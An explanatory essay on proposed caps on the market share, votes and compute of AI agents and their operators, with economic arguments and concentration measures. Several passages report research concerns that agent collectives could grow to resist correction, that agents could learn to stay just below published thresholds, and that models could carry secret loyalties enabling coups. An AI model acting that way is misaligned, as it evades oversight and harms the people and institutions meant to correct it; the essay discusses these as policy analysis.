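# Limits on the market share, voting power and computing power of AI agents and their operators

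## What a structural cap is and why it has been proposed for AI agents

A structural cap limits how much of something one party may hold or control, whether or not that party has done anything wrong. Regulators, legislators and company founders have put such caps on payment firms, banks and shareholders. Researchers and legislators have since proposed them for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as buying, trading, voting or writing code, with little step-by-step human direction. Some proposals apply to the agents, and others apply to their operators, the people or organisations that run agents and are responsible for them. The proposed caps cover market share, votes and computing power ("compute").

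AI agents make an operator's size unusually hard to limit. A shop that wants a second salesman has to find and pay one, whereas an operator can add a thousand copies of a sales agent by paying for the compute to run them, and can delete them the same afternoon.

### Caps, conduct rules and trigger thresholds

The limit of six tickets per buyer for each event on Taylor Swift's 2023 Eras Tour was a structural cap. It applied to a fan buying for a family of seven as well as to a tout, and nobody had to prove bad intent to enforce it.

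US law backs such limits with a conduct rule, which punishes an act. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act makes it illegal to circumvent the technical measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce its own posted limits. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on the Act in a 2025 complaint against a Maryland broker, Key Investment Group. The agency alleges that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a single Taylor Swift concert. That is an average of between five and six tickets per account, so every account may have stayed within the limit, and the breach appears only in their combined total. Dividing a holding among several identities to stay under a cap is called splitting or, in computer science, a Sybil attack.

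A trigger threshold is a size above which extra duties begin. In the UK a business must register for value added tax once its taxable turnover for the last 12 months goes over £90,000, according to the government's guide *Register for VAT*. Registration brings tax and paperwork but does not limit how large the business can grow.

AI law already contains some trigger thresholds, which impose duties on companies that exceed them but, unlike caps, do not forbid exceeding them. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI legislation, defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing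 catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, but it may still train much larger models.

Competition authorities make a related distinction between the remedies they impose on firms. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines behavioural or conduct remedies as those that change how a firm operates, while other remedies change the structure of the market. In some proceedings, authorities can order either type without finding any wrongdoing. A measure that doesn't depend on fault is therefore not necessarily a cap, because a cap must also limit what a party holds.

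### The five parts of a cap

Anyone who drafts a cap has to settle five matters, and the ticket limit shows each of them in miniature.

- What the cap counts. Tickets are easy. For agents it could be sales, completed tasks, votes, chips, or the operations that go into training a model.
- Out of what total. Six tickets are six tickets, however large the stadium. A limit of a quarter of the market needs a definition of the market, and a firm can slip under the limit if it persuades the regulator to draw the market wider.
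- Who counts as one party. The attribution rule decides which accounts, agents or companies to add together. Ticketmaster looked at accounts, credit cards and internet addresses, and sometimes sent a code to the buyer's phone. SB 53 adds up companies under common control.
- The limit itself, as a number or a percentage.
- What happens when a party crosses it. A seller can refuse the sale. A company can ignore the surplus votes. A regulator might levy a fine, stop the firm from taking new customers or order it to sell something.

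The sections below cover the arguments for and against limiting size, then measurement, attribution, the limits in markets, votes and compute, and finally detection and enforcement.

### From model to running copy

One AI agent is harder to define than one ticket buyer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model plus two layers of software. One layer, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The other, the scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and other services. Different companies often supply these parts. For example, HubSpot, a business-software firm, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models. The HubSpot customer who configures an agent and sets it to work is its operator. Each time the agent starts a job, a new copy of it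 runs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) calls such a copy an "instance" and gives a single chat session as an example.

A cap can attach to any link in this chain, and a cap on one link leaves gaps at the others.

| What the cap binds | What it adds together | What slips past it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All use of one model | A developer that releases a near-twin under a new name |
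| Developer | All use of one company's models | An operator that builds a large position on several companies' models |
| Operator | All agents that one organisation runs | Many operators that depend on one developer |
| Agent | All copies of one agent | An operator that runs several different agents |
| Running copy | One session or task | An operator that starts more copies |

Many agent operators already depend on a few model developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Ten operators could each hold a tenth of a market, below any likely cap, even if all ten used the same model. A price rise, outage or safety fault at that model's developer would then affect the whole market at once. Nine of the 30 agents let users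 choose among model providers, which reduces the dependence somewhat.

Agents can far outnumber their operators. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human principals, or nearly 90 agents per person. A cap on each agent on such a platform would do almost nothing to limit a person.

Counting the agents themselves is harder still. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another by its persistent and coherent goals. A cap on operators requires only thin identity, but a cap on agents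 seems to require thick identity as well, which Arbel and colleagues think is far harder to establish than a person's identity because agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) offers a partial technical solution, proposing identifiers that could link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that started them.

### The proposal to limit agents themselves

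The fullest case for limiting the size of agents, as distinct from companies, is in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as one system, which the developer can then test, correct and contain. The paper starts instead from the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which is that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

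Their example is a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent coordinates the job, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find the trends. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favor such groups, because the strongest model costs too much for most tasks and businesses will settle for cheaper specialists. Shared communication standards make it easy for those specialists to find one another and trade work. There might also be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. Tests of each agent would miss it, so an observer would have to watch for groups that routinely solve problems, across a wide range of fields, that their members cannot solve alone.

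Dividing up the work on a financial report is far from general intelligence, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. Reid and colleagues point to some experimental evidence for the weaker claim that groups of agents acquire properties nobody gave them. In one study, populations of language-model agents settled on shared conventions without central direction and developed strong collective biases. In another, researchers prompted agents to think about what the others might do, and the agents took on stable, specialised roles. Neither result amounts to a jump in general capability. Part of the original argument is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle software tasks of less than three hours, whereas agents in late 2026 often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single agents become more capable, there is less need for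 a patchwork of them. This weakens the argument from patchy skills more than the argument from cost, since a cheap specialist can still undercut an expensive generalist.

If the hypothesis holds, the size of a group of agents is itself a safety concern. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the collective intelligence of coordinated agents may grow with their number and with how densely they interact, provided there is enough compute to run them. A large enough group could outcompete the rest of the market and then use its resources to resist correction.

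Some evidence supports the first step towards such a position. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same team, cites preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. The worry is that the winners spend their gains on more compute, become more capable and win again. Reid and colleagues call this sort of entrenchment "substrate capture". They treat the full loop as an extrapolation, which seems right. Their suggested correctives include taxes, ceilings and reallocation, which they expect to work best for resources that a platform already tracks, such as reputation scores.

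*Distributional AGI Safety* discusses this remedy in section 3.4.4, "Anti-Agent-Monopoly Measures". The measures are meant to prevent any single agent, orchestrator (an agent or system that assigns work to others), owner of agents or collective of agents from amassing outsized power and compute within the market where the agents trade. Tomašev and colleagues place them in the outermost of four layers of defence, alongside liability law and insurance. The inner layers cover the design of the market, the safety of each agent, and monitoring.

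The proposal leaves most of the five parts of a cap unspecified. Power can't be counted the way compute can, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting methods that sociologists use to find powerful people in social networks, together with an inventory of each agent's tools and resources. The total is whatever the market contains. The proposal lists four types of party but gives no rule for choosing among them when they overlap, although elsewhere the paper requires every agent to carry an identifier tied to a verified legal owner. It describes the limit only as "outsized".

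The paper is vague about the consequence of accumulating too much compute or power. A summary table lists "taxation on excessive or dangerous compute/power accumulation", but section 3.4.4 does not mention a tax, a rate or a way to assess one. It recommends extra inspection for entities that seek power excessively, and further research into how existing safeguards against centralisation might become protocols for agents. Extra inspection is closer to a trigger threshold than to a cap, and a tax makes growth more expensive without forbidding it. The paper's resource quotas and circuit breakers, which are part of its market design, are closer to hard limits.

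Tomašev and colleagues also warn that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, which is a problem for any cap with a published number. They recommend that monitors keep the exact trigger conditions hidden. That may work for surveillance, but an operator can hardly comply with a secret limit on its holdings, and it would have good grounds to object if a regulator punished it for crossing one.

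*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents a later, more detailed design, with progressive taxes on agent enterprises and penalties that start when a standard index of market concentration passes a set level. The paper lists what is still missing: a justification for the tax rates, an estimate of the harm at which intervention becomes worthwhile, an estimate of the cost of redistribution, and any defence against large enterprises that coordinate to get around limits on each individual enterprise. According to the paper, these gaps leave "a stated intention rather than an enforceable economic institution".

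### Market share, votes and compute

A market-share cap limits one party's share of total sales, transactions or tasks over a stated period. The body that runs India's instant-payment network has adopted one for payment apps, but caps for AI agents remain proposals and experiments. *AgentCity* (2026), a research design for a marketplace in which agents bid for work, limits how far task assignments may be concentrated among a few agents.

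A voting cap disregards a holder's votes above a set number or percentage, but doesn't limit how many shares or tokens the holder can own. Some companies have such a cap in their statutes. The idea also suits decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens and whose software carries out the decisions. Those who wrote the corporate caps had human and company shareholders in mind, and the caps apply to an AI agent only through the holdings it votes. This could matter a good deal where many token holders delegate their votes to the same agent.

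A compute ceiling can limit the chips that a party may hold, the size of a training run, or the share of a company's compute that may go to a particular use. Draft international agreements include ceilings on chips and training runs, but none of these agreements is in force. California's SB 27, a bill of December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill does not yet specify the percentage. Operators can also limit their own agents. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on resources, spending and the number of copies to contain agents that replicate without permission, but an operator can lift a cap that it sets for itself.

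## The arguments for and against limiting size

Competition authorities mostly act after a firm has misbehaved. A cap on size applies before any misconduct, so anyone who proposes one has to explain why a party that has done nothing wrong should have to stop growing.

### When correction would come too late

A regulator can correct a party only while the regulator is the stronger of the two. A party that keeps growing may become stronger than the regulator before it does anything punishable. If that is a real danger, its size has to be limited before then. Tomašev and colleagues make a version of this argument about groups of agents, which they fear could use their resources to resist correction. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the argument about companies, which resist by lobbying. They cite findings that companies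 and trade associations have an outsized influence on American politics, and add that powerful firms also lobby on matters well outside their own business, such as tax and labour law.

Supporters of size limits rely on the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, regulators know too little about it to regulate well. By the time they know enough, its makers are strong enough to block regulation.

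That dilemma is partly an argument against caps. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) take it as a warning about acting too early as well as too late, and give the example that capping the maximum power of agents could also limit innovation. Narechania and Sitaraman would answer that regulators already know the facts that matter. Models change quickly, but the structure of the industry that supports them is fairly stable, with one dominant designer of AI chips and three large cloud companies. This argument is convincing for chips and cloud services but less so for agents, because the products and leading operators are still changing.

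### Compounding advantages and unequal bargaining

Early limits would matter more if small leads tend to grow. Sharp and colleagues describe how this could happen. A dominant firm uses its private data to build better agents, which attract more users, who supply more data. It can also afford to run more agents on its own processes and research than a small rival can. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) adds that customers become increasingly hard to win away, because an assistant that has spent years handling someone's email and shopping knows things about that person that a competitor's assistant does not. Incumbents can also buy promising rivals before they grow.

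An advantage in capability compounds only if further gains keep bringing benefits. Sharp and colleagues note that for many tasks they may not. They add that models are becoming cheaper to run, so "good enough" agents could serve most people even while the best models stay ahead. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see the arrival of agents as an unusual chance for newcomers to displace incumbents.

These replies weaken the argument about switching costs less than the argument about capability. But a size cap is poorly suited to the problem of switching costs, because a customer who cannot take years of history to a competitor is just as stuck with a firm that has a quarter of the market as with one that has two thirds. Kapoor and colleagues propose agents that users control, shared technical standards, public access to computing power and models, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out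 competitors.

A related argument is that AI agents would give wealthier people an advantage in everyday transactions that people now conduct on more equal terms. In preliminary studies that Tomašev and colleagues cite, more capable agents negotiated better deals, and access to good agents, and to many of them, depends on money. Sharp and colleagues call the general problem "agentic inequality" and separate three gaps: whether a person has an agent, how good it is, and how many the person can run. They worry that corporate agents could exploit weaker consumer agents, and one of their examples of the gap in numbers is a well-funded group that uses many agents to overwhelm a public consultation.

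Agents could also narrow the gap between shoppers and companies. A decent consumer agent can compare prices and spot deceptive practices on a scale no human shopper could, so even a buyer with the weaker agent may do better than a buyer today. Limiting how many agents each person may use would suit the public consultation, where the harm comes from the number of agents, but it would not constrain a retailer with one excellent negotiating agent. In that case, a guaranteed minimum for shoppers seems more useful than a cap. Sharp and colleagues discuss one called "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a baseline level of AI assistance.

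### Coups and single points of failure

The most alarming argument for limiting size is that a leader with enough capable AI may become able to take over a country without persuading many people to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has so far needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse. AI systems may become able to do much of these people's work, and they might obey whoever controls them. The report describes three routes: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

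Caps mainly address the risk that one developer has exclusive access to advanced AI. If several independent developers have comparable systems, none of them can easily overpower the rest. Caps do much less to prevent secret loyalties, which a small team could plant in a model that a government later buys. A cap on companies also would not restrain a head of state who commands the government's own systems.

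*Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, prompted by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such capabilities have tended to spread quickly to other laboratories and will probably reach open models too. A smaller group could then disrupt a government by attacking its digital infrastructure at a well-chosen moment, which undermines the assumption that only the largest party is dangerous. However, disrupting a government is easier than replacing one. Holding on to power probably takes far more AI labour than one such attack, and the size of a party's holdings would still matter for that.

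Concentration can also cause unintended harm, since an outage at one provider stops every service that depends on it. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that customers of a failed cloud company often can't restart on a competitor's systems because the two companies' systems aren't interoperable. They also imagine a single medical model whose flawed training leads doctors everywhere to make the same wrong diagnosis.

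More firms do not guarantee more variety, though. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. He finds signs of one among American developers, which have mostly pursued ever-larger language models. A cap could replace one provider with four that buy the same chips and train similar models in similar ways.

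### What large firms do better

The cost of training a model is largely fixed, because a company pays it once no matter how many customers it serves. If four companies each train an equivalent model to serve a quarter of the market, society pays for the same training four times. Narechania has argued elsewhere that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Where this is true, a market-share cap raises costs, which may be passed on to customers.

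Size can help research as well. Corrigan reports that larger firms tend to invest more in research and compete more effectively abroad. Competition pushes firms to innovate, but very intense competition cuts the profits that pay for research and makes it easier for rivals to copy the results. Economists describe the relationship as an inverted U, with the most innovation at moderate levels of competition. The classic example of size helping research is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where monopoly profits from long-distance calls paid for work that led to the semiconductor, the laser and the solar cell.

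A secure monopolist may also hold back its own inventions. According to Corrigan, AT&T withheld the answering machine and the speakerphone for fear that they would harm its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license its patents, more than 7,800 in all, without royalties. Economists later estimated that the settlement raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%, and that small and medium-sized companies were responsible for much of the increase.

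That episode is better evidence for making large companies share their patents than for limiting their size. The settlement opened AT&T's patents and barred the company from other industries, but did not limit its share of the telephone business. The gains came from giving others access to AT&T's inventions, and would perhaps have been smaller if the government had first shrunk the company, since it was paying for the research.

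### Rules in advance or judgment afterwards

The main argument for judging conduct afterwards, instead of limiting size, is that firms often grow because customers like what they sell. A limit on size then penalises success, while a court can examine a particular act and punish only that. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends an AI version of this argument called "permissionless innovation", under which companies build and sell freely and harms are dealt with when they appear. The US Supreme Court gave a related reason in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), warning that making a dominant firm share the source of its advantage may reduce the incentive to invest in it. The Court also held that monopoly power is not unlawful without anticompetitive conduct.

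Narechania and Sitaraman reply that American antitrust law, the main body of law for judging conduct after it happens, works badly in this industry. Cases take years, and by the end the market may have consolidated in ways that no court can undo. Enforcers have limited staff and must bring a separate case against each offender. Private lawsuits only partly make up for this, since a company may hesitate to sue a rival whose model or cloud service it depends on.

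The courts have also narrowed the law. A firm that accuses a rival of selling below cost to drive it out of the market has to show both that the rival did so and that it could probably recover its losses later. In a 2009 case, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for access to its lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to sell to them at wholesale. A model developer could squeeze agent operators in the same way by charging them a high price for its model while selling its own agent cheaply.

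This is a strong case for writing rules in advance, but only part of a case for caps. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep antitrust enforcement and add bans on owning several layers of the industry at once, duties to treat customers equally, interoperability rules, public alternatives and cooperatives. Their proposals do not include a ceiling on market share. A duty of equal treatment is a conduct rule, even though the legislature writes it before anyone has misbehaved. They credit such rules with the growth of internet applications, because the companies that owned the lines could not favour their own services. A defender of caps must also argue that some parties would become too strong for such rules to restrain them.

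### Races at home and rivals abroad

A supervisor can watch three developers more closely than thirty, and three may feel less pressure to cut corners than thirty would. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, formally models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can raise the chance of disaster, especially when risk-taking matters more to winning than skill does.

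The model leaves out what a developer without rivals might do. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a dominant firm escapes the pressure that normally forces it to improve its products, and that accuracy and privacy are among the likely losses. A small group of rich firms may also find it easier to influence the body that supervises them. On this model, a market-share cap might make a race worse because it tends to add competitors, whereas a ceiling on training runs limits how far every competitor can go without adding more of them.

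A national limit also leaves foreign companies free to grow. If size helps a company compete abroad, as Corrigan reports, a country that caps its own firms may cause them to lose customers to foreign ones. He argues that an industry with many different kinds of firm is the better defence against foreign competition. He suggests that if the United States had fostered one, a cheap and accessible competitor like China's DeepSeek might have appeared there first. This is reasonable speculation, but it supports only limits that make room for new domestic firms. A ceiling on the size of training runs holds every domestic developer to the same maximum, so the case for it depends much more on whether other countries adopt it too.

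### Frozen rankings and the enforcer's power

Caps can also protect the firms they are meant to restrain. If four operators hold 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, a cap of 30 per cent forces the largest to shed 15 points. If those customers move to the next two operators, the shares become 30, 30, 30 and 10. Only the smallest operator can then grow its share without breaking the cap, so the other three have little reason to cut prices or improve their agents.

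Rankings can also freeze without a cap. Narechania and Sitaraman cite economic models of "kill zones", markets in which investors refuse to fund start-ups because a dominant platform would probably crush them. In such a market, a cap at least guarantees some room for competitors. The objection that caps freeze rankings is much stronger where the leader keeps changing, because a cap may stop the next challenger just as it overtakes the incumbent.

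Limits on size also give power to whoever enforces them. The enforcer has to define the market, decide which affiliated companies to count together and declare a breach, and each decision can be worth a great deal to one firm or another. An official could use that power to reward friends, and the industry could capture the official. A published numerical limit leaves less room for favouritism than an open-ended judgment about whether a firm is too powerful, but some of the discretion moves into the definitions, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

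### When a hard limit beats a tax

A government that wants to make some party smaller can order a reduction, or it can tax size and let the party decide how far to shrink. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper on economic planning, gives a formula for choosing between the two. With perfect information the choice makes no difference, because for every limit there is a tax that leads to the same result. The results differ when the regulator is unsure what the reduction will cost.

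Let q be the size of the reduction, B(q) its benefit to society and C(q) its cost. The marginal benefit is the gain from one more unit of reduction. Its slope, B″, is negative because the first units do the most good. The marginal cost rises as the easy reductions run out, so its slope, C″, is positive. The regulator aims for the point where marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost, but the true marginal cost turns out higher or lower than expected, with variance σ². A hard limit produces the planned reduction anyway. Under a tax, the party shrinks until its marginal cost equals the tax, so a cost surprise of θ changes the reduction by θ/C″ in the opposite direction. That saves money when shrinking is expensive, at the price of an unpredictable result. On average, the advantage of the tax over the limit is:

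Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

The tax is better when Δ is positive, and the limit is better when Δ is negative. The sign depends only on B″ + C″, so the limit is better when marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises. More uncertainty about cost increases the advantage of the better policy but does not change which one is better.

In an invented example, an operator has half the market for shopping agents. The regulator's best estimate of the right share is 30 per cent, a reduction of 20 points. At that level, one more point of reduction would bring $100 million of benefit and is expected to cost $100 million. The marginal cost rises by $2 million with each point, so C″ = 2. The marginal cost may turn out to be $10 million higher or lower than expected, with equal probability, so σ² = 100. A cap of 30 per cent reduces the share by 20 points in both cases. A tax of $100 million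 per point reduces it by 15 points if costs are high and by 25 if they are low.

| | Steep harm (B″ = −8) | Flat harm (B″ = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs high: 5 points less reduction under the tax | Saves $525m, loses $600m of benefit | Saves $525m, loses $505m of benefit |
| Costs low: 5 points more reduction under the tax | Costs $475m, adds $400m of benefit | Costs $475m, adds $495m of benefit |
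| Tax compared with cap | $75m worse | $20m better |

Harm is steep when a small increase in size above some level does much more damage than the same increase below it. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. The size at which a company could just resist correction would be a similar threshold. If each extra point of market share only lets a firm raise its prices a little further, the harm from each point is closer to constant and a tax looks better. Weitzman also observed that a tax can be a disastrous choice far more often than a limit can, and expected planners who feared very bad mistakes to prefer limits.

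Applying this to concentrated power requires several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The harm has to be measurable in money and depend on one quantity, such as market share or chips held, which is at best a proxy for power. The curves also have to be smooth near the target, but a real tipping point is more like a step. If a regulator doesn't know where the step is, the expected harm rises gradually across the range where it might be, which weakens the case for a hard limit.

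The formula also assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about harm. For AI they may well be related, because the operator with unexpectedly capable agents would lose the most by shrinking and might also be the most dangerous. Weitzman showed that such a link favours the limit over a tax, since this operator would shrink the least under a tax.

He found that many independent producers favour the tax, since those who can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. In the steep case above, five operators with independent costs would make the tax slightly better. But that result requires the harm to depend only on the total across operators. The harm from concentrated power also depends on how that total is divided, since one operator with half of a market is a different problem from five with a tenth each.

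The case for a tax over a limit also depends on how fast power accumulates. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that economists favour taxes for carbon dioxide because five or ten years of emissions are a tiny part of the stock in the atmosphere, so each extra tonne does nearly the same harm. The same reasoning supports a tax if an operator gains power slowly, over years of collecting data. But a company's chip holdings can grow much faster, and one year's purchases may be a large part of the total.

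*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extended the analysis to governments that take one another's policies into account when regulating pollution. It found that each government should still choose between a tax and a limit by the sign of the original formula, provided that their uncertainties are independent. The result concerns only which of the two to use, so a government could still set either one too loosely to protect its own firms.

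A government can also combine a tax with a limit on size. Weitzman points out that a tax with a floor and a ceiling on quantities does better than either a tax or quantity limits alone. For AI operators, that could mean a tax that rises with size and a hard cap near the level at which correction might fail.

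## Measuring concentration in AI

A regulator must measure size before capping or taxing it. Published figures for AI vary so widely that the same market can look competitive or highly concentrated in the same month, depending on what the analyst counted.

### Three measures of one market

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest few firms, usually the top three or four. In the earlier example of four operators with 45, 25, 20 and 10% of a market, the top three hold 90%. The figure would be the same if one firm had 88% and two others had 1% each, so it is a poor guide to whether one firm dominates.

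The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

45² + 25² + 20² + 10² = 2,025 + 625 + 400 + 100 = 3,150

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the largest firm here has less than half of the market but accounts for nearly two thirds of the index. Small firms barely affect the index, which is useful because data on them are usually poor.

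The same index is 0.315 when shares are written as fractions. Dividing 1 by 0.315 gives the effective number of firms, 3.2, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 3.2 firms of equal size.

Under the 30% cap from the earlier example, the shares become 30, 30, 30 and 10. The leader loses a third of its business, but the top three still hold 90%. The HHI falls only to 2,800, and the effective number rises only to 3.6. An HHI of 2,800 is the highest possible under a 30% cap. The cap would have to be a little under 19% to guarantee an HHI below 1,800.

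American competition authorities currently consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration on blockchains, traces the history of this threshold. It was 1,800 from 1982 until the 2010 merger guidelines raised it to 2,500, with moderate concentration starting at 1,500. The 2023 guidelines restored the 1,800 figure. This is a trigger threshold: if a merger would leave the market above 1,800 and add more than 100 points to the index, the authorities presume that the merger is harmful, but no firm has to shrink.

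Whether a market counts as highly concentrated can depend on which threshold is used. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the HHI of the market for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which raises the effective number of firms from 2.2 to 4.8. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The paper calls the result "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 guidelines, but 2,086 is well above the current threshold for a highly concentrated market.

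### Tokens, dollars and requests

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word, and developers usually charge by the token. OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Its weekly total rose from about 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

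Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) measured this traffic by tokens and by spending over the four weeks to mid-April 2026, calculating spending by multiplying each developer's tokens by its average price. Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens and 46.3% of the spending, while DeepSeek, which charges very little, had 6.3% of the tokens and 0.9% of the spending. Among the developers that the analysis names, the HHI works out at about 1,190 by tokens, far below the American threshold, and 2,910 by spending, far above it, although both figures cover the same customers and weeks.

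The trend also depends on the unit. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tracked OpenRouter from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that concentration among developers, measured by what customers paid rather than by tokens, rose by 72%.

Dollars seem the better unit if the worry is that a firm will spend its income on more compute or charge captive customers more. Tokens better reflect how much work a model does, but only roughly. Some models use far more words than others to give the same answer, so an operator could breach a token cap by choosing a wordy model. Agents also use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. Developers also give some models away. In one week of late October 2026, according to OpenRouter, a free model from the Chinese developer MiniMax handled 12.6 trillion tokens, one and a half times as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

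OpenRouter also counts requests. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek had 26.5% of them, OpenAI 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%, and the HHI across all developers was about 1,630. But some tasks take far more requests than others. An agent may need one request to sort an email and several hundred to repair a program. Counting completed tasks would suit agents better, and *AgentCity* can apply the HHI to task assignments because its marketplace records every one. Elsewhere, a regulator would first have to decide whether sorting an email and repairing a program count equally.

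All of these figures describe an unusual part of the market. They leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer, everyone who uses ChatGPT, and any request that a customer keeps private. People who buy through a reseller presumably do so partly to switch models easily, so the data probably overstate how readily the average customer would move to a cheaper model.

### Users and revenue

Market shares are hard to calculate from user counts because customers often use several models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey report by the venture capital firm a16z, cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Those figures add up to about 140%, but the shares in an HHI must add up to 100%, so whoever calculates it has to divide each customer among its suppliers.

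Surveys that do this differ on who leads. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025), another venture capital firm, put Anthropic at 32% of business usage, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. a16z put OpenAI at about 56% of business spending. The gap may come from the difference between use and spending, from timing, or from who answered. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that Menlo surveyed 150 people and has invested substantially in Anthropic.

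Company accounts aren't comparable either, because developers differ in how they record sales made through other companies, such as cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic books the whole price of such a sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20%. If each had sold $100 of service this way, Anthropic would have reported $100 and OpenAI $20, so Anthropic would have appeared to have 83% of a market that the two shared equally.

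### Chips owned and chips used

Measuring compute avoids some of these problems, since a chip has a known capacity whatever its owner charges. Epoch AI, a research organisation, converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor by comparing how many operations each can perform at its peak.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns around a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If the other four split the remaining 46 percentage points equally, the five contribute about 1,150 points to the HHI, and any unequal split would make it higher.

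Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute, hardly appear in its ownership figures. It also leaves out smuggled chips and puts a large minority of the total under "Other".

Concentration can also be measured by who uses the chips rather than who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading developers in December 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI ranks first on this measure, though it owns almost no chips. The developers' shares of the five-company total give an HHI of about 2,220.

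| What is counted | Largest share | HHI | Effective number | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, spring 2026 (Codesota) | Google, 15% | 1,190 | 8.4 | Price; direct customers; small developers |
| Estimated dollars for the same traffic (Codesota) | Anthropic, 46% | 2,910 | 3.4 | Direct customers; small developers |
| Requests on OpenRouter, October 2026 (OpenRouter) | DeepSeek, 27% | 1,630 | 6.1 | Size of each request; direct customers |
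| AI compute owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Google, about 25% | At least 1,150 | At most 8.7 | Who rents the chips; smuggled chips |
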